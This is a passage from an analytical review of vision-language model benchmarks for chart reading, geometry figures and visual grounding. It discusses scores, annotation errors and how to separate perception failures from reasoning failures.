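For the other half, a language model turned the written summaries that accompany Statista's charts into questions. The researchers discarded a question if its answer did not appear in the chart's data table. This removed many faulty questions, but it also left a set in which nearly every answer was a value or label from the chart and needed no calculation. In the original paper, the best model that worked without the charts' data tables scored 63.6% on the machine-generated half and 40.1% on the human-written half. Its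 overall score of 51.8% averages these two quite different tests.

*ChartQAPro* reports that by 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL 89.5%, Gemini 87.2% and GPT-4 85.7%. At 90%, the margin of error for 2,500 questions is about 1.2 points, so the first two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Faulty reference answers probably account for some of the remaining errors. In a sample of 500 human-written questions, two workers agreed on only 79% of the answers, even ignoring typos and differences in wording.

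The similar scores concealed large differences. On ChartMuseum, a harder suite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.4% and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 38.5%.

Some models may also have learned the style of the test. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) took 174 questions from ChartQA and two older sets, kept the charts and wrote new questions about them. SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% on the original questions to 28.7% on the new ones, while the proprietary models scored about the same on both. Wang and colleagues suspect that the open models' training data, which included these benchmarks' training sets, was too similar to the test data.

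### CharXiv: describing and reasoning

Wang and colleagues built CharXiv from 2,323 charts in scientific papers on eight subjects. Graduate students picked charts that looked different from the ones already chosen, and many of the charts have several panels. Each chart comes with two kinds of question:

- Four descriptive questions, drawn from 19 templates, ask about basic elements such as the title, the axis labels or the number of labelled ticks. One of the four is unanswerable, for example because it asks about a legend that the chart lacks.
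- One reasoning question, chosen, edited or written by a person, requires comparison, approximation or calculation. It needs no specialist knowledge, and its answer is a short text or number that GPT-4o compares with the reference.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions and 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly. People scored 92.1% and 80.5%. The best open model, InternVL Chat V1.5, scored 58.5% and 29.2%. Models that reasoned well also described charts well, but some models described charts fairly well and reasoned poorly.

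GPT-4o's accuracy also varied with the type of answer. It was lowest, at 34.5%, when the answer was a number that might not be printed on the chart, while people scored 83.4% on these questions. It was highest, at 61.6%, when the answer was a general phrase, but the model got 39.4% of those questions right without seeing the chart.

Descriptive questions do not test every skill that reasoning questions need. Model 1 from the example could do well on descriptive questions by naming the axes, counting the ticks and finding the legend, yet misjudge the height of every bar. Those errors would appear only in its reasoning score, as would Model 2's calculation errors in its own.

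### ChartQAPro: more kinds of charts and questions

ChartQAPro has 1,341 charts from 157 online sources (99 sources, according to the published version of the paper). A third of the charts are dashboards or infographics. To measure visual variety, its developers converted the images into vectors with an image encoder and calculated the average distance between the vectors. The average was 0.53 for ChartQAPro, compared with 0.26 for ChartQA and 0.27 for CharXiv.

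The 1,948 questions fall into five types. More than half (1,081) require mathematical or visual reasoning. The others are conversations in which each question builds on the last (311), claims to check against the chart (244), multiple-choice questions (214) and hypothetical questions, such as what a value would be if a trend continued (98). Some questions cannot be answered from the chart. People wrote the first examples, language models generated more, and people then revised or removed them.

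People scored 85.0%. The models' scores, and even their order, depended on the prompt:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 55.8 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.9 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 37.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best only when prompted to reason step by step. That prompt raised its multiple-choice score from 51.4% to 78.0% but slightly lowered its score on conversations.

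ChartQAPro groups its questions by what a user might ask rather than by the skill needed to answer them. Checking a claim, for example, may require reading one printed number or comparing ten lines. A low fact-checking score therefore does not show whether a model misreads charts or makes logical errors.

### When the chart prints its values

Many charts print each value next to its bar, so a model can answer by reading the numbers without judging any heights. To find out how far this gets a model, Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list all the text in each chart, including printed values but no estimates, without seeing the question. The model then answered from this list alone:

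| Benchmark | With the chart | With the extracted text only |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| ChartMuseum | 61.3 | 15.2 |

On ChartQA, the text alone was enough for most of the score. The test therefore gives a model little reason to use the bars, though this does not prove that the model ignores them when it has the chart. Reading printed values is still a useful skill, and probably the right approach for a person too. A high ChartQA score is fair evidence that a model can handle labelled business charts, but poor evidence that it can read unlabelled ones.

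One way around the problem is to leave the values off the charts. More than 75% of the images in ChartBench have no printed values, according to *ChartAgent* (2025), a paper about a chart-reading agent. Models do much worse on these, but the charts are synthetic, and scoring needs a tolerance because models have to estimate the values.

ChartMuseum instead asks for comparisons, which have one right answer even if nobody can read the exact values. Thirteen computer scientists wrote its 1,162 questions without help from language models, using charts from 184 websites. Each question has at least four possible answers, which limits guessing. The writers also labelled each question as textual, visual, answerable either way, or requiring both. All the models received a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are three of the 2025 scores on the 1,000 test questions:

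| Model | Visual (510) | Both needed (133) | Either way (234) | Textual (123) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.4 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 68.3 | 38.5 |

People scored 93.0% on a sample of 100 questions and got 56 of its 57 visual questions right, so the visual questions were not harder for people. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score by only 1.4 points.

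ChartMuseum avoids asking for unlabelled values, however, so it would not directly test the mistake that Model 1 made. Tang and colleagues also generated plots without text and asked the model to find, for example, all the histograms with a long left tail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became steadily less accurate as the number of histograms grew, while people's accuracy stayed about the same in a small study with some of the paper's authors as participants.

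A model may also read every number correctly but connect it to the wrong place. *TerraArt* (2026) tests this with maps and charts by asking the same kind of question about a picture and about a text description. For a line chart, the text gives the values of the two lines in question at the relevant point. For a contour map, where the model must say whether a point is higher or lower than its surroundings, an added sentence gives the elevations printed nearest to the point, the arrangement of the contour lines around it, or both. If the nearby numbers don't help a model but the arrangement does, the model probably has trouble relating numbers to places rather than reading them.

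### Scores in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best models had far exceeded the original scores on these suites:

| Suite | People | Best model in the original paper | Claude Mythos 5, no tools | Claude Mythos 5, with tools | Best model without tools, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 80.5 | 47.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93 |
| ChartQAPro | 85.0 | 55.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 72 |
| ChartMuseum | 93.0 | 63.0 | 85.9 | 93.2 | 86 |

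The scores for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, come from the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* and, for CharXiv, from the wiki page *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. In *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) list the July scores, which come from an analysis by their company, Surge AI. Their table shows that the models had no tools, but not which prompt or reasoning effort was used. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may score higher.

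The tools added 7.3 points to Claude Mythos 5's score on ChartMuseum but only 1.3 on ChartQAPro. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes them as an image-cropping tool and a place to run code with image-processing libraries, which a model can use to enlarge a crowded corner of a chart or measure a bar in pixels. A score with tools is a reasonable guide for users whose software provides them, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model sees. Anthropic also replaced the model that grades the answers because the old one had trouble with formatting, so small differences from earlier scores may not reflect differences between the models.

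Progress on ChartQAPro has nearly stopped. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 71.2% and Claude Mythos 5 71.6%, with a margin of error of about two points. Garre and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks to faulty reference answers.

The strongest models have mostly closed the gap between describing charts and reasoning about them. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 37 points higher on CharXiv's descriptive questions than on its reasoning questions. A model that scores 93% on the reasoning questions can score at most seven points higher on the descriptive ones, a smaller gap than the nearly 12 points for people.

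Smaller models still score much lower on reasoning questions than on descriptive ones. In March 2026 results collected by Wizwand (2026), a site that tracks benchmark scores, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 83.0% on descriptive questions and 46.4% on reasoning questions, almost the same as GPT-4o two years earlier. InternVL3.5-8B scores 72.2% and 44.4%, and GPT-5 nano scores 64.4% and 31.7%. Larger models that reason at length do better on the reasoning questions. Wizwand lists 79.5% for Qwen3.5-27B in its reasoning mode, about the same as people.

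The gap between visual and textual questions on ChartMuseum has narrowed as well. A model that scores 85.9% gets 141 of the 1,000 questions wrong. Even if all 141 were among the 510 visual questions, it would get 72% of the visual questions right, compared with 53.3% for the best model of 2025.

### Charts that professionals use

Chartography, which Garre and colleagues published in August 2026, is much harder. It has 100 tasks from 12 professional fields, with charts such as survival curves, candlestick charts of share prices and wind-speed maps. A practitioner wrote each task, and three other experts checked it.

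It also replaces the fixed 5% tolerance with a range that the expert sets for each chart. On one wind-speed map, the accepted range is 140 to 150 mph. Relaxed accuracy with a reference of 150 would accept 157 and reject 141. For a growth chart with fine gridlines, the experts allow 0.5 cm in either direction, while a 5% tolerance would allow 5.5 cm for a height of 110 cm. About half the tasks have such ranges, and the others require an exact number or a category.

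Each model received the question and the chart in a single message, without tools or examples, and answered every task 20 times. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Default reasoning | Highest reasoning setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | not in the top 20 | 29.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3 | 16.7 |

Garre and colleagues tested 12 models at two reasoning settings. With more reasoning, 11 of them scored higher, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. They argue that longer reasoning cannot correct a misreading of the chart.

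The scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one leading model failed, and gives credit for an answer with several parts only if every part is right. As with CC-OCR v2, the scores are therefore lower than they would be on ordinary material. The published margin of 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol is also too narrow, because it leaves out variation from the choice of tasks. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind, the score could easily change by several points.

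Garre and colleagues conclude that most failures come from visual perception, such as misreading sparsely labelled axes or three-dimensional surfaces. But the benchmark gives a single score for tasks that require professional knowledge, accurate reading and sometimes a calculation, such as finding a building's design wind speed. A low score can show that a model is not ready for this work, but a user would have to go through the model's answers step by step to find out why.

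## Controlled figures for testing geometry

When a researcher draws a geometry figure from a list of coordinates, the coordinates determine every length, angle and intersection, so a short program can compute the right answer without an annotator. The researcher can also change one property and keep the rest the same, for instance by moving two circles closer together or by printing a length on the figure instead of in the question. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, that property is the cause.

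*A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists three levels of information that a model has to extract from a mathematical image: basic elements such as points and lines, relations such as two lines being parallel, and quantities such as lengths and angles. A mistake at any level carries over into the reasoning that follows.

### What MathVista and MathVision mix together

Two widely used tests of visual mathematics, MathVista and MathVision, do not measure these levels separately from one another or from mathematical skill. MathVista combines 6,141 problems from 28 existing datasets, and MathVision has 3,040 competition problems in 16 subjects. According to *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 49.9% on MathVista, where people scored 60.3%, and 23.98% on MathVision. A competition problem about a circle may require a model to notice that a line is a tangent, recall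 a theorem about tangents and solve an equation. A model that fails at any of these steps scores zero on the problem, so the score does not show which step failed.

Many of MathVista's questions are also not really mathematical, as the redundancy analysis showed. By late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had passed the human average on the benchmark, according to *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024). A capability suite may not help here, because *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* puts MathVista and MathVision into a single "Math & Logic" ability.

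### One triangle in two versions

A single problem shows what a controlled test can separate. In a text-rich version, the model gets a plain drawing and this text: "In triangle ABC, point D lies on BC, and a line joins A to D. AD is perpendicular to BC. AB = 13, BD = 5 and DC = 9. How long is AC?" The solution takes two steps:

1. Triangle ABD has a right angle at D, so AD² = 13² − 5² = 144 and AD = 12.
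2. Triangle ADC also has a right angle at D, so AC² = 12² + 9² = 225 and AC = 15.

The text contains everything the model needs, so it can ignore the drawing.

A figure-only version removes the text and puts the question "AC = ?" in the picture. The drawing has a 13 beside AB, a 5 below BD, a 9 below DC and a small square at D that marks the right angle. The mathematics is the same, but the model first has to find D on BC, match each number to its line and recognize the square. *CVIF* (2026), a paper on reading geometric diagrams, similarly notes that after a model recognizes a number and the letter at a corner, it still has to work out which two lines form the angle.

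Misreadings lead to wrong answers even if the calculation is perfect:

| What the model reads | AC² | AC |
|---|---|---|
| BD = 5, DC = 9 (correct) | 13² − 5² + 9² = 225 | 15 |
| BD = 9, DC = 5 (numbers swapped) | 13² − 9² + 5² = 113 | 10.6 |
| BD = 5, BC = 9 (9 taken as the whole side) | 13² − 5² + 4² = 160 | 12.6 |

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 such problems in the text-rich version and 50 in the figure-only version. The 20 failures in the text-rich version come from reasoning, missing knowledge or arithmetic. The further drop of 30 comes from having to get the information from the figure, but it does not show which of the readings failed. A correct answer does not prove that the model read the figure correctly either, because a model that overlooks the square marking a right angle may assume the angle is right anyway.

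### Moving information from the text to the figure

*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 2,612 problems: 1,746 in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 about functions. Annotators sorted the information in each question into three kinds. Descriptive information repeats what anyone can see in the drawing ("D lies on BC"). An implicit property is a relation that takes a closer look to see ("AD is perpendicular to BC"). An essential condition is a measurement that a plain drawing does not give ("AB = 13"). They then wrote six versions of every problem, five of which include the figure.

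Zhang and colleagues tested 15 VLMs and two text-only models on a sample of 788 problems, and ten college students provided the human baseline. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Version | Information in the text | Added to the drawing | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Description, properties, measurements | Nothing | 54.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | Properties, measurements | Nothing | 41.4 | 70.9 |
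| Vision-intensive | Measurements | Nothing | 34.9 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | Properties | Measurements | 34.4 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | None | Measurements, properties, the question | 31.6 | 66.7 |

The sixth version is a blind run, in which some models did better than with the figure.

The most informative step is from text-dominant to text-lite, which removes only sentences that repeat the drawing. The students' score hardly changed, but GPT-4V lost 13.3 points, so it was apparently relying on the text for information that was also in the drawing. From text-dominant to vision-only, GPT-4V lost 23.1 points and the students lost 4.5. Guessing would score 12.4%, so GPT-4V kept 45% of its above-chance accuracy and the students kept 92%.

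Two of the other comparisons are harder to interpret. The students lost 9.5 points when the text no longer stated the properties, so some drawings probably do not make clear whether, for example, two lines are exactly perpendicular. A model's loss at that step is therefore not all due to poor perception. The vision-only version also puts the question into the picture, so it tests reading as well as geometry.

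One way to address the first problem is to calculate in advance how much a picture can reveal. *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (2026) tests 17 VLMs on matched questions about 210 crystal structures, asked once with rendered images and once with exact coordinates in text. A separate geometric calculation estimates whether the rendered views contain enough information to recover the structure. If the calculation shows that they do, missing visual information can't explain why a model fails with the images but succeeds with the coordinates.

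MathVerse has a second scoring rule, which gives 70% of the score to the key steps in a model's solution and 30% to the final answer. GPT-4 extracts the steps and GPT-4V marks each one. Across the five versions with a figure, GPT-4V averages 39.4 on final answers and 54.4 under this rule, so two MathVerse scores are comparable only if they use the same rule. The step scores also depend on how well GPT-4V, itself one of the models under test, reads the figures. It sometimes misread graphs of functions, so Zhang and colleagues had to give it written notes about them.

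By 2025 some models still did much worse on problems given as figures than on problems given as text. *CapGeo-Bench* (2025) added a description of the figure, written by a captioning model, to the vision-only problems. Claude Opus 4 rose from 44.8% to 73.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 8.6% to 66.4%. The paper concludes that perception, not reasoning, is the bottleneck, which seems likely for Claude Opus 4. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is harder to interpret because 8.6% is below the chance baseline. The model may have failed to read the question in the picture or to give its answer in a usable form, rather than had trouble with the geometry.

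### New values for the same problem

The triangle in the example has sides of 13, 14 and 15, a combination that appears in many textbooks, so a model could answer 15 from memory. With AB = 10, BD = 6 and DC = 15, the same two steps give AC = 17, and the memorized answer is wrong.

Zou and colleagues built DynaMath on this principle. They collected 501 seed questions, including 107 from MathVista and 27 from MathVision, and left out any whose picture was too complicated for a program to draw. Students wrote a solution to each question, which became the basis of a Python program that picks new conditions at random, draws a new figure and computes the answer. The figure changes in 470 of the programs, and only the text changes in the other 31. The programs vary numbers, shapes, positions, colours, function types and network structures. About 38% of the seed questions are plane, solid or analytic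 geometry.

The test uses ten variants of each seed, 5,010 questions in all, and 14 VLMs took it. It has two scores. The average is the usual percentage of right answers. The worst-case score counts a seed only if the model solves all ten variants:

| Model | Average, all topics | Worst case, all topics | Average, plane geometry | Worst case, plane geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 35.3 | 49.9 | 22.1 |
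| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 26.9 | 52.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1 | 28.3 | 48.1 | 27.3 |
| People | 77.3 | – | 79.9 | – |

Like circular evaluation, the worst-case score heavily penalizes occasional errors. But random errors are not the main reason for the low scores here. When Zou and colleagues asked four models the same question five times, the answers agreed 92% to 99% of the time. On 21.8% of the seed questions, GPT-4o solved some variants and consistently failed others.

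One seed question is whether |x − a| is differentiable at x = 0. The graph is a V with its corner at x = a, so the answer is yes unless a = 0. In most variants where the corner was elsewhere, GPT-4o still placed it at x = 0 and answered incorrectly. Another seed question is to find the period of a wave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered 2π, the period of the ordinary sine function, whatever the graph showed.

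Zou and colleagues say the variations pose no challenge to people, but they did not measure that directly. Twenty students answered two variants of each seed, 1,002 questions in total, and got nearly a quarter wrong. They did not answer all ten variants of any seed, so there is no human worst-case score to compare with the models'.

Testing with new values also does not separate perception from reasoning, because the model has to both read and solve each new triangle. In an analysis of 169 failures by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zou and colleagues attributed 33.1% to misreading the figure, 26.6% to reasoning, 18.9% to calculation and 17.8% to invented information. The method itself may cause some of the calculation errors, since random values make the arithmetic awkward.

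### Questions that need no theorem

The most direct way to test perception is to ask only about what is in the picture. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduces BlindTest, which is modelled on an optician's eye exam and has seven tasks, each with 120 to about 1,800 generated images. In five of them the model has to count the times two lines cross, overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, or the paths between two stations on a simple subway map. In the other two it has to say whether two circles touch or overlap, or name the circled letter in a word. The images vary in properties such as size, line thickness and spacing, and every question comes in two wordings.

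In *Euclid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a test called Geoperception from 1,584 high-school textbook figures that an earlier dataset had already described formally. They turned these descriptions into 11,655 questions of seven kinds, such as "What is the point lying on line YB?" or which of two lines is longer. To avoid borderline cases, they left out angles within ten degrees of a right angle and compared two lines only when the shorter was less than 70% as long as the longer. An answer that lists only some of the right points earns partial credit, and one that includes a wrong point earns nothing.

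*VisOnlyQA* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses both real and program-generated figures. PhD students wrote 900 questions about real figures from benchmarks such as MathVista, MMMU and ChartQA, covering geometry, chemical structures and charts. Programs generated another 700 questions, along with their figures and answers. Each true/false question also appears in a negated form, so a model gains no advantage by always answering "true".

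| Test | Models | Best model | Best score | People | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | 4 main models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8 | 100 (assumed) | 24.0 (guessing) |
| Geoperception | 10 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.0 | – | 16.5 (GPT-4o mini without the image) |
| VisOnlyQA, real figures | 23 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.6 | 93.5 | 34.2 (guessing) |
| VisOnlyQA, generated figures | 23 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4 | 95.0 | 30.5 (guessing) |

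Kamoi and colleagues report a score of 79.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on real figures, but its scores on the ten tasks average 69.6 when weighted by the number of questions. The same weighting reproduces the other models' averages.

On Geoperception, every model scored below 30% on finding the points that lie on a line, which is the first step in the figure-only triangle problem. None could tell acute from obtuse angles better than a model that had no image. On VisOnlyQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 66% accurate at judging statements about which triangles a real figure contains, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for people.

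Because BlindTest's images are generated, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues could look for the cause of errors by moving the overlapping shapes apart and changing nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting the shapes rose from 66% to 100% for circles and from 78% to 100% for pentagons. The model could evidently count and understand the question, so the overlap must have been the problem. They also found a cause unrelated to sharpness of vision. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because the arrangement resembled the Olympic logo.

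To find out where the information gets lost, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors from the image encoders of two small open models. The probe solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had captured the necessary information and the language models failed to use it. Kamoi and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B have the same image encoder but different language models, and after training on similar questions they scored 54.6% and 65.0% on the generated figures. This fits the earlier finding that a stronger language model raises visual scores, and suggests that the gain doesn't come only from better knowledge and reasoning. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* found, however, that longer reasoning can lower scores on perception tasks.

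### How far the old scores still hold

All of these scores come from models released between 2023 and the first half of 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. On VisOnlyQA's real figures, GPT-4o scored 48.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about a year later, scored roughly 70%. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, scored 49.3%.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combined MathVista, MathVision, DynaMath and a science test, then removed questions that had faults, that models could answer without the image, or that nearly all models solved. On the remaining questions, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 62.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.2%, GPT-5 46.1% and the small InternVL3.5-8B 28.2%. These scores are lower than the same models would get on the original tests, because the easiest questions are gone. The remaining questions still separate models, but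 the scores do not show whether a model lost points in reading the figures or in the mathematics.

Two papers from October 2026 argue that models still read figures poorly. *CVIF* calls perception errors the primary cause of failure in geometry, but it relies on diagnostic studies from 2025. *TriGeoBench* takes problems from Chinese exams and has models rewrite each figure in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. Current models still struggle to recover fine relations, labels and spatial constraints from the figures. Rewriting a figure is a stricter test than a five-option question because a single misplaced point makes the drawing wrong.

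### Are generated figures too artificial?

Some tests use bare shapes, for example by asking whether two circles overlap. The obvious objection is that such shapes are rare in training data, so a model may fail on them and still do well on the images people actually use. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA but only 75.4% on counting the crossings of two lines.

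Generated images may also make models look better than they are. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) showed models a group of similar objects and asked how one differed from the rest. GPT-4o's F1 score was 89.2 on generated grids of simple shapes and 47.6 on photographs. Claude's scores were 86.7 and 48.2. The comparison is not a fair test of realism, however, because the grids have three possible answers, of which exactly one is right, while the photographs have seven, and several can be right at once.

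VisOnlyQA allows a fairer comparison because it includes some of the same questions about real and generated figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% on triangles in real figures and 68% in generated ones, and 52% and 67% on quadrilaterals. The generated figures were if anything a little easier, even though they contain more lines on average. The model's overall score is lower on the generated set mainly because that set has no charts or chemical structures, which the model read well, and includes a task on angles between three-dimensional objects, on which it was close to guessing. The source of the figure does not seem to matter much for simple shapes.

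The failures also occur outside line drawings. *VisRes Bench* (2025) is a controlled test that uses natural images, and most of the models it covers scored near the random baseline on most tasks. They reasoned well when given the same information as text, but had particular trouble extracting geometric and spatial features from the images.

Generated figures are better defended as a way to isolate a cause, which is their purpose, than as imitations of what users request. Researchers cannot use a photograph to show that spacing makes the difference between 66% and 100%, because they cannot move the objects in it and keep everything else the same. Whether the cause matters depends on the task. The result on crossing lines matters to a user who wants to know where two curves intersect, but not to one who wants the labels read from a sales chart.

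### Limits of the design

Comparing text with a figure is fair only if both contain the same information, and text can easily contain more. If the text version of the triangle problem is the code that draws it, the code might place A at (0, 12) and C at (9, 0). A model can then calculate AC with the distance formula, √(9² + 12²) = 15, without using the right angle, the point D or any of the three printed lengths. *TriGeoBench* notes that raw code can reveal the exact parameters of the construction. A model that does better with the code may have skipped some of the geometric reasoning.

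A good score on simple shapes also does not predict a good score on harder material. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks covering material such as charts and documents, but scored 50.2% on BlindTest, compared with 58.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tests of pure perception measure something that broad benchmarks largely do not, so a buyer would need both.

A program that generates test questions can also generate training questions. Kamoi and colleagues trained six open models on 10,000 generated examples for each of seven tasks. All six became nearly perfect at comparing the sizes of three-dimensional objects, and the models with seven billion or more parameters also improved considerably on lengths and areas in real figures. The same amount of training made almost no difference on questions about the angle between two three-dimensional objects. Training on generated figures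 can therefore raise a model's score on one task without improving its perception of geometry in general, so a high score after such training is convincing evidence of general improvement only if the model also does well on kinds of figures that the generator cannot produce.

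## Grounding tests that ask for a location

In a grounding test, the model gets an image and a phrase, such as "the mug on the left", and has to return the object's location as a box, a point or a mask that marks every pixel of the object. Geometry tests also cover positions and relations, but the answer is a word, a letter or a number.

### Boxes, points and masks

Suppose a photograph is 1,600 pixels wide and 1,000 high. The reference box for the mug is [200, 100, 400, 300], so it runs from x = 200 to x = 400 and from y = 100 to y = 300, measured from the top left corner. A model outputs [240, 120, 440, 320].

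1. The boxes overlap from x = 240 to 400 and from y = 120 to 300, an area of 160 × 180 = 28,800 pixels.
2. Each box has an area of 40,000, so together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 28,800 = 51,200.
3. The IoU is 28,800/51,200 = 0.56, which passes at the usual threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75.

The tester needs a mask of the mug to score a predicted point. The point (270, 200) is on the body of the mug and scores 1. The point (370, 200) is in the gap inside the handle and scores 0, although it is well inside the reference box. A point near the rim scores the same as one in the middle, so a pointing test checks whether the model can locate the object but not whether it can identify the object's full extent.

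For masks, IoU compares sets of pixels. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU of each item, giving every item equal weight. Cumulative IoU (cIoU) divides the total overlap by the total combined area, so large objects count more. If a model's overlap is 90,000 pixels out of a combined area of 100,000 for a bus, and 0 out of 1,000 for a bird, its mIoU is 45% and its cIoU is 89%.

### The RefCOCO family

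Many box and mask scores come from three datasets built on photographs from COCO, a large collection in which people had already outlined the objects. All three use images with at least two objects of the same kind, so "the giraffe" alone does not identify which one is meant.

*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* describes the two-player game used to collect RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. One player sees an image with one object highlighted and writes a phrase for it. The other sees the image and the phrase and clicks on the object they think it describes. If the click is right, both earn points and swap roles. Players could write anything for RefCOCO, but the game banned location words for RefCOCO+, so they had to describe appearance.

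In *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015) collected the RefCOCOg descriptions without using a game. They asked one worker to describe an object and another to click on it. They kept the description only if the click fell inside the object's mask, and otherwise collected a new one, for up to three rounds. With no partner waiting, workers wrote much longer phrases.

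| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location words | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Average length | 3.6 words | 3.5 words | 8.4 words |
| Objects | 50,000 | 49,856 | 54,822 |
| Phrase for the same giraffe | "giraffe on left" | "giraffe with lowered head" | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" |

A model that confuses left and right should therefore lose more on RefCOCO than on RefCOCO+. None of the three datasets is a good test of locating small objects. In RefCOCOg, for example, every object's box fills at least 5% of the image.

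### Faulty labels

In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024), Chen, Wei and colleagues checked the validation and test sets of three benchmarks by hand. They found errors in 14% of the annotations in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg. The errors included typos, phrases that did not match the object, and inaccurate boxes.

Removing the faulty items raised scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points. CogVLM-Grounding, the strongest VLM tested, went from 92.4% to 94.6% on RefCOCO and from 88.6% to 91.4% on RefCOCO+, which implies that it had scored about 80% on the faulty items in both sets. This is partly because a typo rarely stops a model from finding the object. Models may also have learned the annotators' habits from the training data, in which case some of that 80% comes from reproducing their mistakes.

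RefCOCO's original masks are hand-drawn polygons that cut corners and miss thin parts. In *Moondream Segmentation*, Reid (2026) introduced RefCOCO-M, a new version of the validation set with masks drawn by several models. Reid kept only high-confidence masks, which removed 47% of the objects. Another filter removed 46 samples with slurs, sexualized language or degrading phrases. RefCOCO-M has 1,190 images, 2,080 masks and 5,598 phrases. Reid did not rewrite the remaining phrases, so the new version does not correct the wording errors that Chen and colleagues found.

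These are cIoU scores on the old and new versions:

| System | Type | RefCOCO (validation) | RefCOCO-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General VLM | 63.7 | 70.4 |
| SAM 3 | Segmentation program | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | General VLM that directs SAM 3 | 75.5 | 86.7 |
| LISA | VLM trained to output masks | 74.9 | 72.7 |
| SimpleSeg | VLM trained to output masks | 80.9 | 85.2 |
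| Moondream Segmentation | VLM trained to output masks | 80.2 | 87.6 |

SimpleSeg ranks first on the old masks and third on the new ones, while Reid's own model, Moondream Segmentation, moves from second to first. Better masks are probably one reason, since a precise answer loses points against a crude reference. But the two sets of scores also cover different objects, and the objects kept in the new set are those that segmentation models handle confidently. Scoring the models against the old masks on only the kept objects would separate the two effects.

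### Phrases that fit nothing

By late 2025, several models scored above 90% on the RefCOCO series. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 1,005 items built from high-resolution images. The median description is 40 words long, and the median object covers 1% of the image, with several similar objects around it.

In 201 of the items, the description contains a false detail about the object's appearance, parts, printed text or state, so it fits nothing in the image and the model should return no box. Most of the 25 models scored 0% on these items. A model that always returns a box cannot exceed 80% overall. The best overall score was 45.1%, from Qwen3-VL-235B.

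The failure seems to come partly from training. Models trained on ordinary RefCOCO data learn that there is always something to find. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg phrases mixed with phrases that fit nothing, its score on the 201 items rose from 0% to 27.9%. Extended reasoning, which was off in the main comparison, also led models to reject some descriptions.

### Pointing tests

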